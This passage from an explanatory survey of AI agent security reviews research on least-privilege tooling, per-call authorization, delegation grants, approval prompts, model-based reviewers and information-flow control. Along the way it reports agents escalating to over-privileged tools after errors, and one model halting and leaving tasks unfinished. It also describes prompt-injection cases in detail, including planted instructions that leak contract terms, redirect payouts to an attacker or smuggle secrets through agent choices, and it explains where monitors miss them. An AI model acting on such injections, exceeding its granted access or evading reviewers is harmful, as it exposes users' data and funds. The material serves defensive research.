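In PAuth, a system by Sharma and colleagues, each service works out from the user's request which calls to expect. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of their Citi balance from their Chase account. Chase's server uses a language model to translate the request into a formula for a payment from the user to Citi of the Citi balance divided by four. Citi signs the balance it reports so that the agent can't alter it. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 to Citi but asks the user about any other amount or recipient.

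The researchers tested PAuth on banking, Slack, travel, workplace and shopping tasks. It allowed all 100 ordinary tasks to finish, including 44 that needed at least three tool calls. It also blocked all 634 improper calls, which the researchers had created by changing values, substituting tools or skipping conditions.

The result depends on three demanding assumptions: the request is unambiguous, every service's model translates it correctly, and users review each task before submitting it. Sharma and colleagues expect most translation errors to result in an unnecessary question to the user, because PAuth doesn't automatically allow unexpected calls.

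A request to carry out the tasks in Alice's email would be harder for PAuth to handle, because the user's words don't specify those tasks. PAuth would probably have to ask about many of the calls. Services would also have to adopt the system, and each would receive the user's request, which may be private.

### When no grant is the smallest

MiniScope's calculation and any test that scores agents on excess privilege require a way to decide which of two grants is smaller. Xu (2026) shows in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* that sometimes neither grant is smaller than the other.

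A grant of access is sufficient if it permits every operation the task needs. One grant is smaller than another if the other permits all the same operations and more. Two sufficient grants may each permit an operation that the other doesn't. If neither can be replaced by a smaller sufficient grant, both are minimal, and the task has no single smallest sufficient grant.

For example, two Google scopes each allow a program to read information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service. The first permits 286 methods across 10 services, and 144 of those methods can change something. The second permits 565 methods across 27 services, but only 61 of those methods can change anything. The first seems better for limiting how many services an agent can reach, and the second for limiting damage to data. MiniScope's cost function counts methods, so it would presumably choose the first,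 even though that scope permits more changes.

Xu examined the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish, covering 23,852 Google methods and 22,305 links between permissions and operations in Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's cloud services. No single grant gave the least access for 3.2% of Google tasks and, depending on the type of authorization, for 29.8% to 33.3% of Microsoft tasks. Xu generated the tasks by grouping related operations in the tables, so these percentages don't show how often a working agent would meet the problem.

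Grants that allow the same task can differ widely in what else they permit. Two minimal grants for editing a message in a Microsoft Teams channel permit 6 and 265 operations, respectively. Microsoft rates permissions on a four-level scale, but the options often have the same rating. For example, two permissions rated at the highest level cover 11 and 355 operations, respectively.

Xu suggests showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. Microsoft and Google could also resolve many of these cases by adding intermediate permissions.

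### Do models choose the less powerful tool?

Even with a sensible set of permissions, an agent may have several tools that can do the same job. ToolPrivBench, a 2026 benchmark, tests which one it chooses. Each of its 544 scenarios has three standard tools and three that are more powerful, and any of the six can complete the task. In one scenario, an agent that has to change an employee's manager can use the normal personnel system or write directly to the database, bypassing the usual checks.

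In the benchmark, the first call to each standard tool fails with a temporary error, but a second call succeeds. A choice counts as over-privileged if the agent uses a powerful tool before trying every standard one. According to Parkinson and colleagues, 6 of the 11 agents tested did this in more than 30% of scenarios.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the scenarios on eight models. They tried labelling each tool's description with its type of access and a privilege cost from 1 to 10. They also tried instructing agents to use the least powerful tool and to retry at the same privilege level after an error. The table shows how often agents made an over-privileged choice, followed by how often they finished without using a powerful tool.

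| Model | Over-privileged, no help | With labels | With instruction | With both | Finished safely, no help | Finished safely, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6% | 40.6% | 29.8% | 16.2% | 6.4% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.4% | 48.0% | 21.3% | 6.8% | 11.8% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9% | 3.9% | 7.9% | 2.0% | 69.1% | 51.8% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 5.7% | 5.0% | 0.9% | 3.9% | 30.7% |
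| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 5.5% | 3.9% | 1.7% | 5.5% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 19.1% | 9.9% | 2.9% | 18.8% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 50.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 11.9% | 20.0% |

Labels showing each tool's privileges reduced over-privileged choices on every model except Claude, which already made almost none. Labels showing response time instead didn't help, so the improvement came from the information about privilege. But on four models, the privilege labels mostly delayed the use of a powerful tool. The agent tried each of the three standard tools once, got an error each time, and then used a powerful one. By then, the benchmark no longer counted that choice as over-privileged.

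The instruction was better at preventing this, perhaps partly because it advises retrying, and every standard tool in the test works on the second try. It might help less with a tool that stays broken. Claude often stopped and reported the errors, which kept its privileges low but left the task unfinished. Llama finished fewer tasks with labels, often because it called tools that didn't exist.

Most agents started with a standard tool and moved to a powerful one only after an error. When nothing failed, the two smaller Qwen models used a powerful tool in 8.1% and 6.1% of scenarios. An attacker who can make a standard tool fail might therefore push an agent towards a powerful one. ToolPrivBench doesn't test deliberate attacks, but the phone app that withheld a refund used similar pressure.

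Xu's results look much better, but the test was easier because the models had a fixed list of options and met no errors. Six leading models, told to choose the grant with the least extra authority, picked a minimal one in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. But in 22.1% of decisions, they chose a grant that another option matched or beat on all four of Xu's risk measures: the number of operations, the number that change something, the number of services, and access to administrative functions.

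### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, who also co-wrote the labelling study, have proposed a scheme called elastic least privilege. An agent starts with a few permissions and can borrow others for a limited time. Borrowed permissions use up a budget for as long as the agent holds them, and the budget gradually refills. In the paper's worked example, write access uses the budget three times as fast as read access, and the agent can hold it for 20 minutes instead of 60. The agent can see these rates and return access early. If the time or the budget runs out, the software that issues permissions withdraws the access, whatever the model does.

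The cost also rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination. The main one resembles Willison's three conditions: untrusted content, sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change something outside. If a session already has a fraction φ of the combination, the software multiplies the cost by

1 / (1 − φ).

The multiplier is 1.5 when a session has one of the three elements and 3 when it has two. The software refuses any request that would add the third. Returning access doesn't remove an element from the session, because the model may still have the private data in its input.

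So far the researchers have demonstrated the scheme only in an illustrative simulation, with values they chose. In it, an injected instruction leads a coding agent to try to collect and publish a user's private code. The agent gains access to eight private repositories before its budget runs out. The ban on the third element stops it from publishing any of the code, and would have done so with any budget. The labelling study suggests that showing an agent the costs might not be enough unless it is also told to keep them low.

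### Tasks that need private data and outgoing messages

Some legitimate tasks need the forbidden combination of private information, untrusted input and the ability to send messages. Suppose a user asks an agent to negotiate a delivery price with a supplier by email and tells it the most they would pay. The agent has to know that limit, read the supplier's messages and reply to them. Even if the agent can access nothing else, a message from the supplier could steer it into revealing the limit.

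MiniScope wouldn't prevent this, because the reply is within the scope the user approved. A Progent rule could restrict the recipient to the supplier, but the supplier is the person who shouldn't learn the limit. Shi and colleagues' example rule for posting to Slack fixes the recipient but leaves the message text unrestricted.

Splitting the work between two agents might not help either. One could know the limit while the other handled the email, but negotiating would require them to communicate. Parisel (2026) argues in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* that reviewing each agent's permissions separately can miss what several agents can do together. Parisel treats any direct link between agents as a possible route for influence in both directions, since even a returned result can contain an injected instruction.

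In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan proposes capping permissions for each job role, choosing permissions within that cap for the current task, and banning risky combinations. A strict ban would rule out the negotiation, so the company would have to make an exception or have someone approve each reply. If it makes an exception, narrow permissions still limit what the supplier can learn, because an agent given only the maximum price can't reveal the rest of the user's mailbox.

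## Who checks each action before it happens?

An agent with only a few tools still decides what to enter into them. Tool exposure determines whether an agent has a refund tool. Per-call authorization checks, outside the model, whether the agent may send this refund, for this amount, to this account. A customer-service agent that handles refunds needs the tool, so tool exposure can't stop it from sending a refund to a stranger. Checking the format of the call doesn't help either, because a stranger's account number has the same format as a customer's.

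### What common frameworks check by default

Many developers build agents with a framework, ready-made code that passes the model's tool calls to the tools. Mellafe Zuvic, who also reported the 27-model sweep described earlier, audited the public source code of three: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. All three limited which tools an agent could use, but none had a fixed check, on by default, that examined the values in a call and refused unauthorized ones.

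LangChain and LangGraph look up the tool the model names, usually check the form of the input, and run the tool. Developers can add a human approval step, but it isn't there by default. LlamaIndex checks that the named tool exists. If it doesn't, LlamaIndex sends the model a "not found" message but doesn't send anyone a security alert. Stripe's toolkit has a list of permitted actions and uses a key whose permissions the business can restrict. Within those limits, it passes on whatever amount or customer the model supplies.

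To show the effect, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a prepared model output that would change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain ran it, and the account changed in a mock payment system. *Delegation Without Trust* reached a similar conclusion about the frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen. Its authors work for VotalAI, which sells this kind of control, but the two analyses were independent.

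Both describe defaults, so they don't show how many working agents lack a check. A developer can put a check inside the tool, as Quarkslab did for its patient records. Stripe's servers may also check more than the public toolkit does.

### How ScopeGate decides

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy is ScopeGate, a program that sits between the model and the tools. The business running the agent writes a policy, and ScopeGate checks each proposed call against that policy without using a model. Suppose the policy lets an agent update a merchant's payout account but lists only the merchant's own verified account as a permitted value. The table shows two calls to the same tool under this policy.

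| Check | Call naming the merchant's account | Call naming an attacker's account |
|---|---|---|
| Does the policy include this tool? | Yes | Yes |
| Are the restricted values on their lists? | Yes | No, so ScopeGate denies the call |
| If the call moves money, is the amount a real number within the limit? | Not applicable | Not reached |
| If the policy requires a code that prevents repeats, is it there? | Yes | Not reached |
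| Result | The tool runs | The tool doesn't run |

ScopeGate also denies the call if an error occurs during any of these checks.

ScopeGate blocked all 48 unauthorized calls in a fixed test set, which used altered names, wrong types of value and odd amounts. The same set had exposed a bug in an earlier prototype, which let through the special value "not a number". In an adaptive test, the model GLM-5.2 spent 40 rounds looking for a way past ScopeGate and learned the reason for each denial. It made 29 unauthorized attempts, and all failed. ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls.

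These tests are small. Even if the ten legitimate calls had been a random sample of everyday use, zero denials would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true denial rate of up to 26%. The security results are mainly evidence that the code has no obvious bugs, since an account that isn't on a list would be expected to fail a check for being on it.

### Who writes the list

ScopeGate works only if an attacker can't change the policy. Text in an email can lead the model to propose a different account, but it can't alter a list the model can't edit. If the model wrote the list, the same email might get the attacker's account added. Mellafe Zuvic therefore requires that no part of the policy come from a model's output, even indirectly, and that the policy stay fixed during a conversation.

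Progent, described in the previous section, would not meet that requirement, because a model writes its rules. The stricter approach is less flexible. An agent under ScopeGate can't pay a new supplier until someone has verified the account. That is probably sensible for payments but would be tiresome for most other tasks.

Lists of allowed values work well for payments because a payment has few values, and a business can usually choose them in advance. It knows its suppliers' accounts and can set a maximum amount, although a limit on each payment doesn't limit the total. But nobody can list every acceptable email. A policy can fix the recipient, but the agent could still send that person a paragraph from the wrong document.

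Kale, in SC Media, proposes checking each call against what the user requested. Software outside the model would record the request and the operation it calls for, sign the record and attach it to every tool call. If the user asked only for a summary of a PDF, a call to change a customer's email address wouldn't match, and the tool would refuse it. This should catch a wrong operation more reliably than a wrong value, because an email to a stranger might still match a request to send an email. Kale would also let the agent draft risky changes but require a separate check before they take effect.

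### Tokens that work at only one server

A tool call may pass through several servers before it reaches the user's data. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), the connector standard, has rules for this, last revised on 28 July 2026. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that hosts the protocol, an MCP server that receives a token checks that the token is valid for that server and that both the token's scopes and the server's own policy allow the call.

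Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) ties each token to one server. The agent's software must name the server when it requests the token, and a server must reject tokens issued for any other. A malicious restaurant-review server therefore can't use the token it receives to read the user's mail through another server. A server also must not forward the agent's token to another service, and must instead get a separate token for that service.

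The protocol also has a rule against the confused-deputy problem, a term it uses more narrowly than most researchers do. Some MCP servers act as proxies, connecting many programs to one outside service under a single identity. Once a user has approved the proxy, the outside service may store that approval and skip its consent page. A malicious program that registers with the proxy could then get access without the user's agreement. The proxy must therefore get the user's consent for each program that registers automatically. The attack is close to Hardy's case, because a program with no right to the data reaches it through a proxy that has that right. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* notes that the July revision deprecated this kind of registration but that some proxies remain exposed.

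According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the revision also now requires an agent's software to verify which authorization server sent a response, if the response includes that information, and forbids it from reusing one authorization server's credentials with another.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional, and tying tokens to one server works only if the authorization server supports it. Even then, a valid token doesn't show whose words prompted the request, which is the larger problem described earlier. *Delegation Without Trust* finds that the protocol partly protects against stolen tokens, but doesn't narrow authority when one agent hands work to another or record whose authority the second agent is using.

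### Narrowing rights at each handover

*DelegateGuard* describes a system for these handovers. In its main example, a user asks an agent to summarize a confidential contract, and the agent hands the formatting to a second agent. The contract contains a planted instruction to send its terms to an outside address.

Each agent has a grant that specifies the purpose of its work, the labels of the data it may handle (L), the operations it may perform (O), the destinations it may send data to (S) and how many further handovers are possible (d). An agent can pass on a new grant only if

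L(new) ⊆ L(old), O(new) ⊆ O(old), S(new) ⊆ S(old) and d(new) < d(old),

and the new purpose falls within the old one. Rights can shrink along the chain but never grow. Here the first agent may read, transform, send and delegate, and may send data to the user or to internal systems. The second may only transform and send, and only to the user. If it tries to send the contract's terms to the outside address, a monitor outside the model blocks it.

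If the user cancels the task, the first grant and every grant derived from it stop working, so an agent further down the chain can't use them even if it starts after the cancellation. In the earlier invoice example, the read-only limit would be part of the grant, so the first agent couldn't lose it by describing the job poorly.

The researchers tested 45 attacks across five workplace tasks, using two small open models. Qwen2.5-7B attempted what the attacker wanted in 42 cases and Llama-3.2-3B in 44. The monitor blocked every attempt, which is unsurprising because each attack required a right that the grant lacked.

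In a longer test, agents could exchange messages and try again after a refusal. Half of the 90 runs included an attack. Data leaked in 38 of the 45 attacked runs (84.4%) without the monitor and in 9 (20%) with it. The agents completed all 45 ordinary tasks with the monitor on.

*Delegation Without Trust* tested a similar system in a simulation with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised second agent could perform all of them if it shared the first agent's token, but only 1.5 on average if it had a token with narrower permissions. The 1.5 figure depends mostly on how small the simulated tasks were, but the result shows that the damage need not grow with the number of connected services.

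### Destinations that outsiders can read

All nine remaining leaks in DelegateGuard's longer test occurred in code review. The agent had details of an undisclosed security flaw, and its job was to post a review comment that outsiders could see. It could leak the details in that comment without exceeding the permissions it had been granted.

*DelegateGuard* proves that a monitor of this type can't rule out such leaks. The monitor's decision depends on who is acting, the purpose, the labels, the operation, the destination and whether the grants are still active, but not on the text. If it permits a harmless comment, it must also permit one containing a secret when all those details are the same. Anyone who can see the destination can then read the secret.

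The monitor could tell the two comments apart if the one with the secret had a label that the harmless one lacked. But in some of the tests the agent declared the labels itself, so a steered agent could leave one off. Labels that an agent can't remove would prevent this, but they wouldn't help in the code-review task, where the legitimate comment also uses data labelled as undisclosed.

In another set of 26 attacks, a filter that blocked every message containing the secret prevented all leaks but also blocked four of five legitimate tasks. DelegateGuard blocked no legitimate tasks but let three attacks through, the same number as a simple list of permitted destinations. It did better than the list in ten other cases, which involved cancelled tasks or the wrong data going to a permitted destination.

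The system also depends on the first grant. When the researchers added one unnecessary outside destination to the grant, 30 of the original 45 attacks succeeded. Other mistakes, such as leaving out the right to send, blocked all 45 legitimate tasks. Writing a good grant for every task is harder than making the checks fast. Each check takes only one or two microseconds, so speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle to using such a system.

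### What an approval prompt shows

Many products instead ask the user to approve actions. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, reviewed 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 requested approval for individual actions. Users know what they wanted, which no list can fully capture, but they need enough information to judge the action.

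*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Planted text leads the agent to copy full invoice rows into a report, and the agent then asks for approval to send it to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look right, so the user can detect the problem only by finding out what went into the file.

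Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers each make 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact values in the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Values, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
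| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information helped, but people took longer and refused a few more legitimate requests. It is less certain that stating the combined effect helped. After adjustment, it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of unsafe requests. Half the requests in the study were unsafe, and people might be less alert in daily use, where unsafe requests are presumably much rarer.

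The study also assumed that the stated effects were correct. In a separate test without participants, the monitor that would produce those statements detected 89.2% of 120 violations, so some prompts would give no warning. Hossain and colleagues cite work showing that the action a user approves can differ from the one the agent carries out.

Uninformative prompts have contributed to real accidents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 31 of them, the prompt showed a command without explaining its effect on the files. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of the 290.

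### How carefully people read

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a much larger test of approval prompts in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. While working on coding tasks, each of 1,053 paid testers saw a prompt to approve a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

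The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than ordinary users. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing these prompts with automatic review. Still, the low rate fits its finding that real users approve 97% of permission prompts, although most of those requests are probably safe. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, perhaps because they read plans more closely or because plans contain more to disagree with.

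People describe themselves as more careful than this. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners who use agents. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Many products offer an "always allow" button to reduce prompts. Wang and colleagues point out that each use of the button widens the agent's access, and that products have no systematic way to narrow it again.

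In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether people do better by setting rules in advance. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had requested.

- One group decided on every action and blocked 59.6% of the seven extra ones.
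- Another group decided on the ten actions that a model had flagged, which included all seven extra ones, and blocked 53.9% of them.
- A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. Together, their rules and later decisions blocked 39.6%.

People in the third group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later. They then approved two thirds of the extra actions they were asked about. They approved 17 of 23 requests to read private messages, compared with 12 of 34 in the group that decided on everything. Having written rules may have made them trust the assistant more, but the study doesn't establish this. Some approvals may not have been mistakes. For example, most people in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which they may have found helpful. The study had no attacker, so it measured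 how people respond to an overeager assistant, not to one that an attacker is steering.

### When a model gives the approval

An approval prompt offers little protection if the agent can answer it, as phone agents often do with permission requests. Their answers can depend heavily on which app the request seems to come from. In one experiment in *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently*, agents working on a calendar task allowed a request in 26 of 32 trials when it appeared to come from the calendar app, and in none of 32 trials when it appeared to come from a music app.

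A separate model can do better if it doesn't read what the agent reads. In Claude Code's auto mode, a model reviews tool calls that could do harm and blocks those it classifies as dangerous or unauthorized. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from Anthropic, explains that this reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the outputs of its tools. Text planted in a web page therefore can't reach the reviewer directly, and an agent steered by that text can't use its explanations to justify its actions to the reviewer.

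The reviewer also checks handovers between agents. The second agent gets its instructions from the first agent instead of from the user, so any task it receives can look authorized. Anthropic therefore has the reviewer check the task before the second agent starts, while the reviewer can still compare it with what the user wrote. In the invoice example, this check might have caught the change from summarizing to paying.

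In Anthropic's early tests, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out and 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but treated the user's words as permission for more than they covered. A fixed rule would avoid that mistake, but someone would have to write it in advance.

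Later results were better. The reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers. An outside company, Trajectory Labs, also tested three Claude models with 720 prompt-injection attempts each, and none of the attempts succeeded in auto mode. This second result is weak evidence about the reviewer, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded without it. The attacks had been developed against an older Claude model and weren't adapted to the models tested.

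Anthropic made auto mode the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026. On 22 October, it announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans, so many people who use agents for mail and files may no longer see a prompt for each action. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on. People may review these changes more carefully than routine prompts, but the testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session.

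## Can rules on data flow stop a leak after the agent has been steered?

Most of the checks in the previous section have no record of where a tool call's contents came from. Information-flow control adds that record. Software outside the model labels each piece of data by origin and sensitivity, passes the labels on as the agent works, and limits where labelled data may go. Its designers assume that attackers will sometimes steer the model. That seems a safe assumption, since according to *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), OpenAI's automated attack system, GPT-Red, consistently got around the defences of GPT-5.5.

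### How labels work

Suppose an agent opens an email from a stranger. The mail tool labels the body "untrusted", because an outsider wrote it, and "private", because it came from the user's mailbox. The agent then writes a summary. The software can't trace which parts of the email influenced which words, so it gives the summary both labels. If the model proposes sending the summary to an outside address, the software checks the labels against the rule for sending mail and blocks the message. This works however thoroughly the email has steered the model, because neither the model nor the stranger can change a label.

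Labels can also name people. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a Microsoft system in which a label can list everyone who may read something. Anything the agent makes from two sources gets only the readers they have in common. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't authorized to see the figures yet, has written to ask about them. Once the agent has read both emails, its reply has the label

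{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex},

so it can't go to Marco without someone's approval. No attacker is involved. If Priya had copied Marco in on her email, the reply could have gone out.

FIDES enforces two rules. A consequential action, such as a payment, may go ahead only if nothing untrusted influenced it. Data may leave only if every recipient is permitted to read it. The second rule limits what data an attacker can obtain through prompt injection, but it doesn't prevent the injection itself.

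The first rule, applied simply, makes an agent much less useful, because everything the agent does after reading a stranger's email counts as untrusted. The main designs avoid this problem in different ways.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

Several systems that restrict data flow build on the Dual LLM pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in April 2023. The pattern gives tools to a privileged model that never sees outside text, and leaves reading that text to a quarantined model without tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's results by placeholders, such as "email summary 1", which ordinary software fills in. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) classes both CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system, and FIDES as versions of this pattern.

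Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains a weakness that the DeepMind researchers found in his original idea. A user asks an agent to send Bob a document that Bob requested at a meeting, and the meeting notes contain both Bob's address and the document's name. The privileged model plans the steps: find the notes, extract the address and document name, fetch the document, and send it. Text planted in the notes can't add a step, but it can lead the quarantined model to extract an attacker's address instead of Bob's, so that the document goes to the attacker.

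CaMeL closes this gap by having the privileged model write the plan as a short program. As the program runs, CaMeL records where each value came from and who may read it. The address came from the notes, so CaMeL treats it as untrusted. It can then prompt the user for approval before sending anything to an address that isn't already trusted under the user's policy.

CaMeL guarantees that outside text can't determine the agent's actions, and its policies limit the data those actions can use. This protection depends on the user's request being honest and on someone writing sensible policies and keeping them up to date. Willison quotes the researchers' claim that CaMeL "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark". That is a good result, but AgentDojo's attacks mostly try to trigger a forbidden tool call, which a fixed plan is well suited to preventing.

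Rules on data flow make agents less flexible. Behuve Research's *Capability-Based Data Flow Enforcement Against Prompt Injection* points out that CaMeL can't carry out the tasks in an email, because the privileged model would have to read the email to plan them. CaMeL would therefore fail at the start of Progent's example of the tasks from Alice, described earlier. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper that acknowledges this trade-off, saying that its secure designs "explicitly prevent [agents] from solving arbitrary tasks".

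Software can check all of a fixed plan before the agent does anything. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker that maps every path CaMeL's program could take and tests each one against rules, such as a ban on sending direct messages to a recipient taken from untrusted text. If a path breaks a rule, the checker returns that path and the privileged model tries again. CaMeL alone would detect the problem only when it reached that step, perhaps after a long and expensive run. The checker assumes that a loop may run any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

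### FIDES: hiding text while the agent works

FIDES lets the agent plan as it goes. When a tool returns text that would add a stricter label to the agent's context, FIDES stores the text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool unread or have a quarantined model extract information from it. It can also open the variable, but everything it does afterwards carries the variable's labels.

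FIDES can also restrict the quarantined model to answers in a fixed format. If the agent needs to know whether an email asks for a meeting, a yes or no is enough. An attacker can't fit an instruction into a yes or no, so the policy may allow the agent to act on the answer.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Attacks succeeded 152 times against the unprotected agent. With FIDES's rules on, the researchers counted no successful attacks, while AgentDojo's own scoring counted three. The researchers excluded cases where the software had blocked the tool call, where their policy allowed the action, or where the attack only altered some text.

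The zero depends on good labels, which the researchers produced by marking a field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it. A company labelling its own data wouldn't have a list of future attacks to work from.

The table shows the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed when nobody attacked them. "Rules only" means the two rules without hidden variables.

| AgentDojo tasks | No protection | Rules only | FIDES |
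|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The averages are 84%, 42% and 50%, so FIDES recovered only a small part of the performance lost to the rules. Some of the remaining loss came from GPT-4o's trouble with variables. With o1, a stronger model at the time, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Today's models would presumably do better, but they couldn't complete the tasks that the policy forbids. Many of the banking tasks involve reading a file and following the instructions in it, and FIDES blocks those on purpose.

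### Leaks through the agent's choices

FIDES's guarantee covers data that the agent copies into a tool call, but not what an observer can infer from which tools the agent calls and in what order. Each yes-or-no choice that depends on a secret can reveal one bit of it. A six-digit security code has a million possible values, so twenty such choices would be enough to reveal it (2²⁰ = 1,048,576).

Costa and colleagues left this gap deliberately. Closing it would amount to forbidding any tool call with publicly visible effects once the agent has read something private. They note that web browsers accept the same compromise. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) objects to this compromise, arguing that the guarantee is weakest where data and control are interchangeable, as they are in a language model, and that leaks of this kind can be made efficient. The paper proves a stronger guarantee that accounts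 for the agent's choices, though it is probabilistic because models are. An attacker who can have the agent email a contract doesn't need twenty signals, so it makes sense to close that larger leak first.

### Prompt Flow Integrity: two agents with different access

*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) describes a system that splits reading and acting between two agents. A trusted agent has the user's full access but sees reference numbers in place of outside text. An untrusted agent reads the text and can use only tools and files that aren't sensitive. When the trusted agent tries to use outside text in a privileged operation, or to follow it as instructions, the system shows the user the text and its source and asks for approval. The agent can therefore carry out the tasks in Alice's email if the user approves.

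No attack succeeded in tests with four models. However, Kim and colleagues counted an attack as a failure whenever the system alerted the user, reasoning that the user might refuse. Users often approve unsafe requests, as the previous section showed, so the real success rate would probably be above zero.

The system raised 1.49 alerts per AgentDojo task, compared with 4.11 for an agent that asked before every tool call. Agents completed 55.67% of tasks without falling for an attack, up from 27.84%. Tasks took 63% longer and cost 88% more. The researchers examined tasks that only the ordinary agent could finish and found that just over half of the failures came from models misusing the reference numbers.

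Only untrusted data coming in triggers an alert, so private data can go out without one. In one of the paper's examples, the agent emails the user's calendar to Alice without an alert, because the user trusts the calendar. That is fine if the user asked for it, but there would also be no alert if the agent picked the wrong Alice.

### ACE: planning without seeing the apps

FIDES and Prompt Flow Integrity assume that the agent's tools are trustworthy. *ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) assumes that an installed app, including its description, may be malicious. The paper demonstrates the danger on an earlier system, IsolateGPT, where a ride-hailing app's description caused the planner to leave a competitor out of a fare comparison.

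In ACE, a model first writes a plan from the user's request alone, using invented apps such as "load document" and "summarize text". A second stage matches each invented app to an installed one. It judges each candidate separately, so one app's description can't affect another's chance of being chosen. Software then checks the labels throughout the plan. It would reject a plan that passes bank details to an email app cleared only for personal data, and it can find a leak that occurs only on the second pass through a loop. Each app then runs in its own container and receives only the data it needs.

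None of the 1,054 attacks in the InjecAgent benchmark got ACE to run an attacker's app. With the best pair of models, ACE chose and ran the right apps in 75.2% of cases. The attacks failed because, by design, ACE never gives an app's output to the models that plan and run the task. The shopping app's demand for contacts before showing a refund wouldn't reach those models, but the user probably wouldn't learn about the refund either.

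ACE also handles only single requests, with no follow-up questions. The user has to label the request and every source of data, which is a lot to ask. If they forget to label the bank details, ACE won't detect the leak.

### First uses in products

In May 2026, Microsoft added an experimental version of FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an agent that sorts bug reports, one of which contains instructions to read a file of secrets and post it in a public comment. The agent can read the file, but reading it marks the session as private. The framework then blocks the comment or asks a person about it.

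If a developer forgets to label a tool, the framework treats it as trusted and public, the most permissive setting. Microsoft has asked developers whether stricter defaults would suit them better. Stricter defaults would clearly be more secure, but an unlabelled tool would then stop many agents from working, and developers might switch the feature off.

GitHub's coding agent, Copilot CLI, also has experimental support, though not for every tool. GitHub's own connector can label what it returns. According to Microsoft, it labels content from public repositories "public" and "untrusted", and content from private ones "private" and "trusted". Treating all private content as trusted is a simplification, since an employee can easily paste a stranger's text into a private repository.

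These are tools for people who build agents. Willison regrets that CaMeL and similar designs don't help users who combine connectors themselves.

### Meta's Rule of Two

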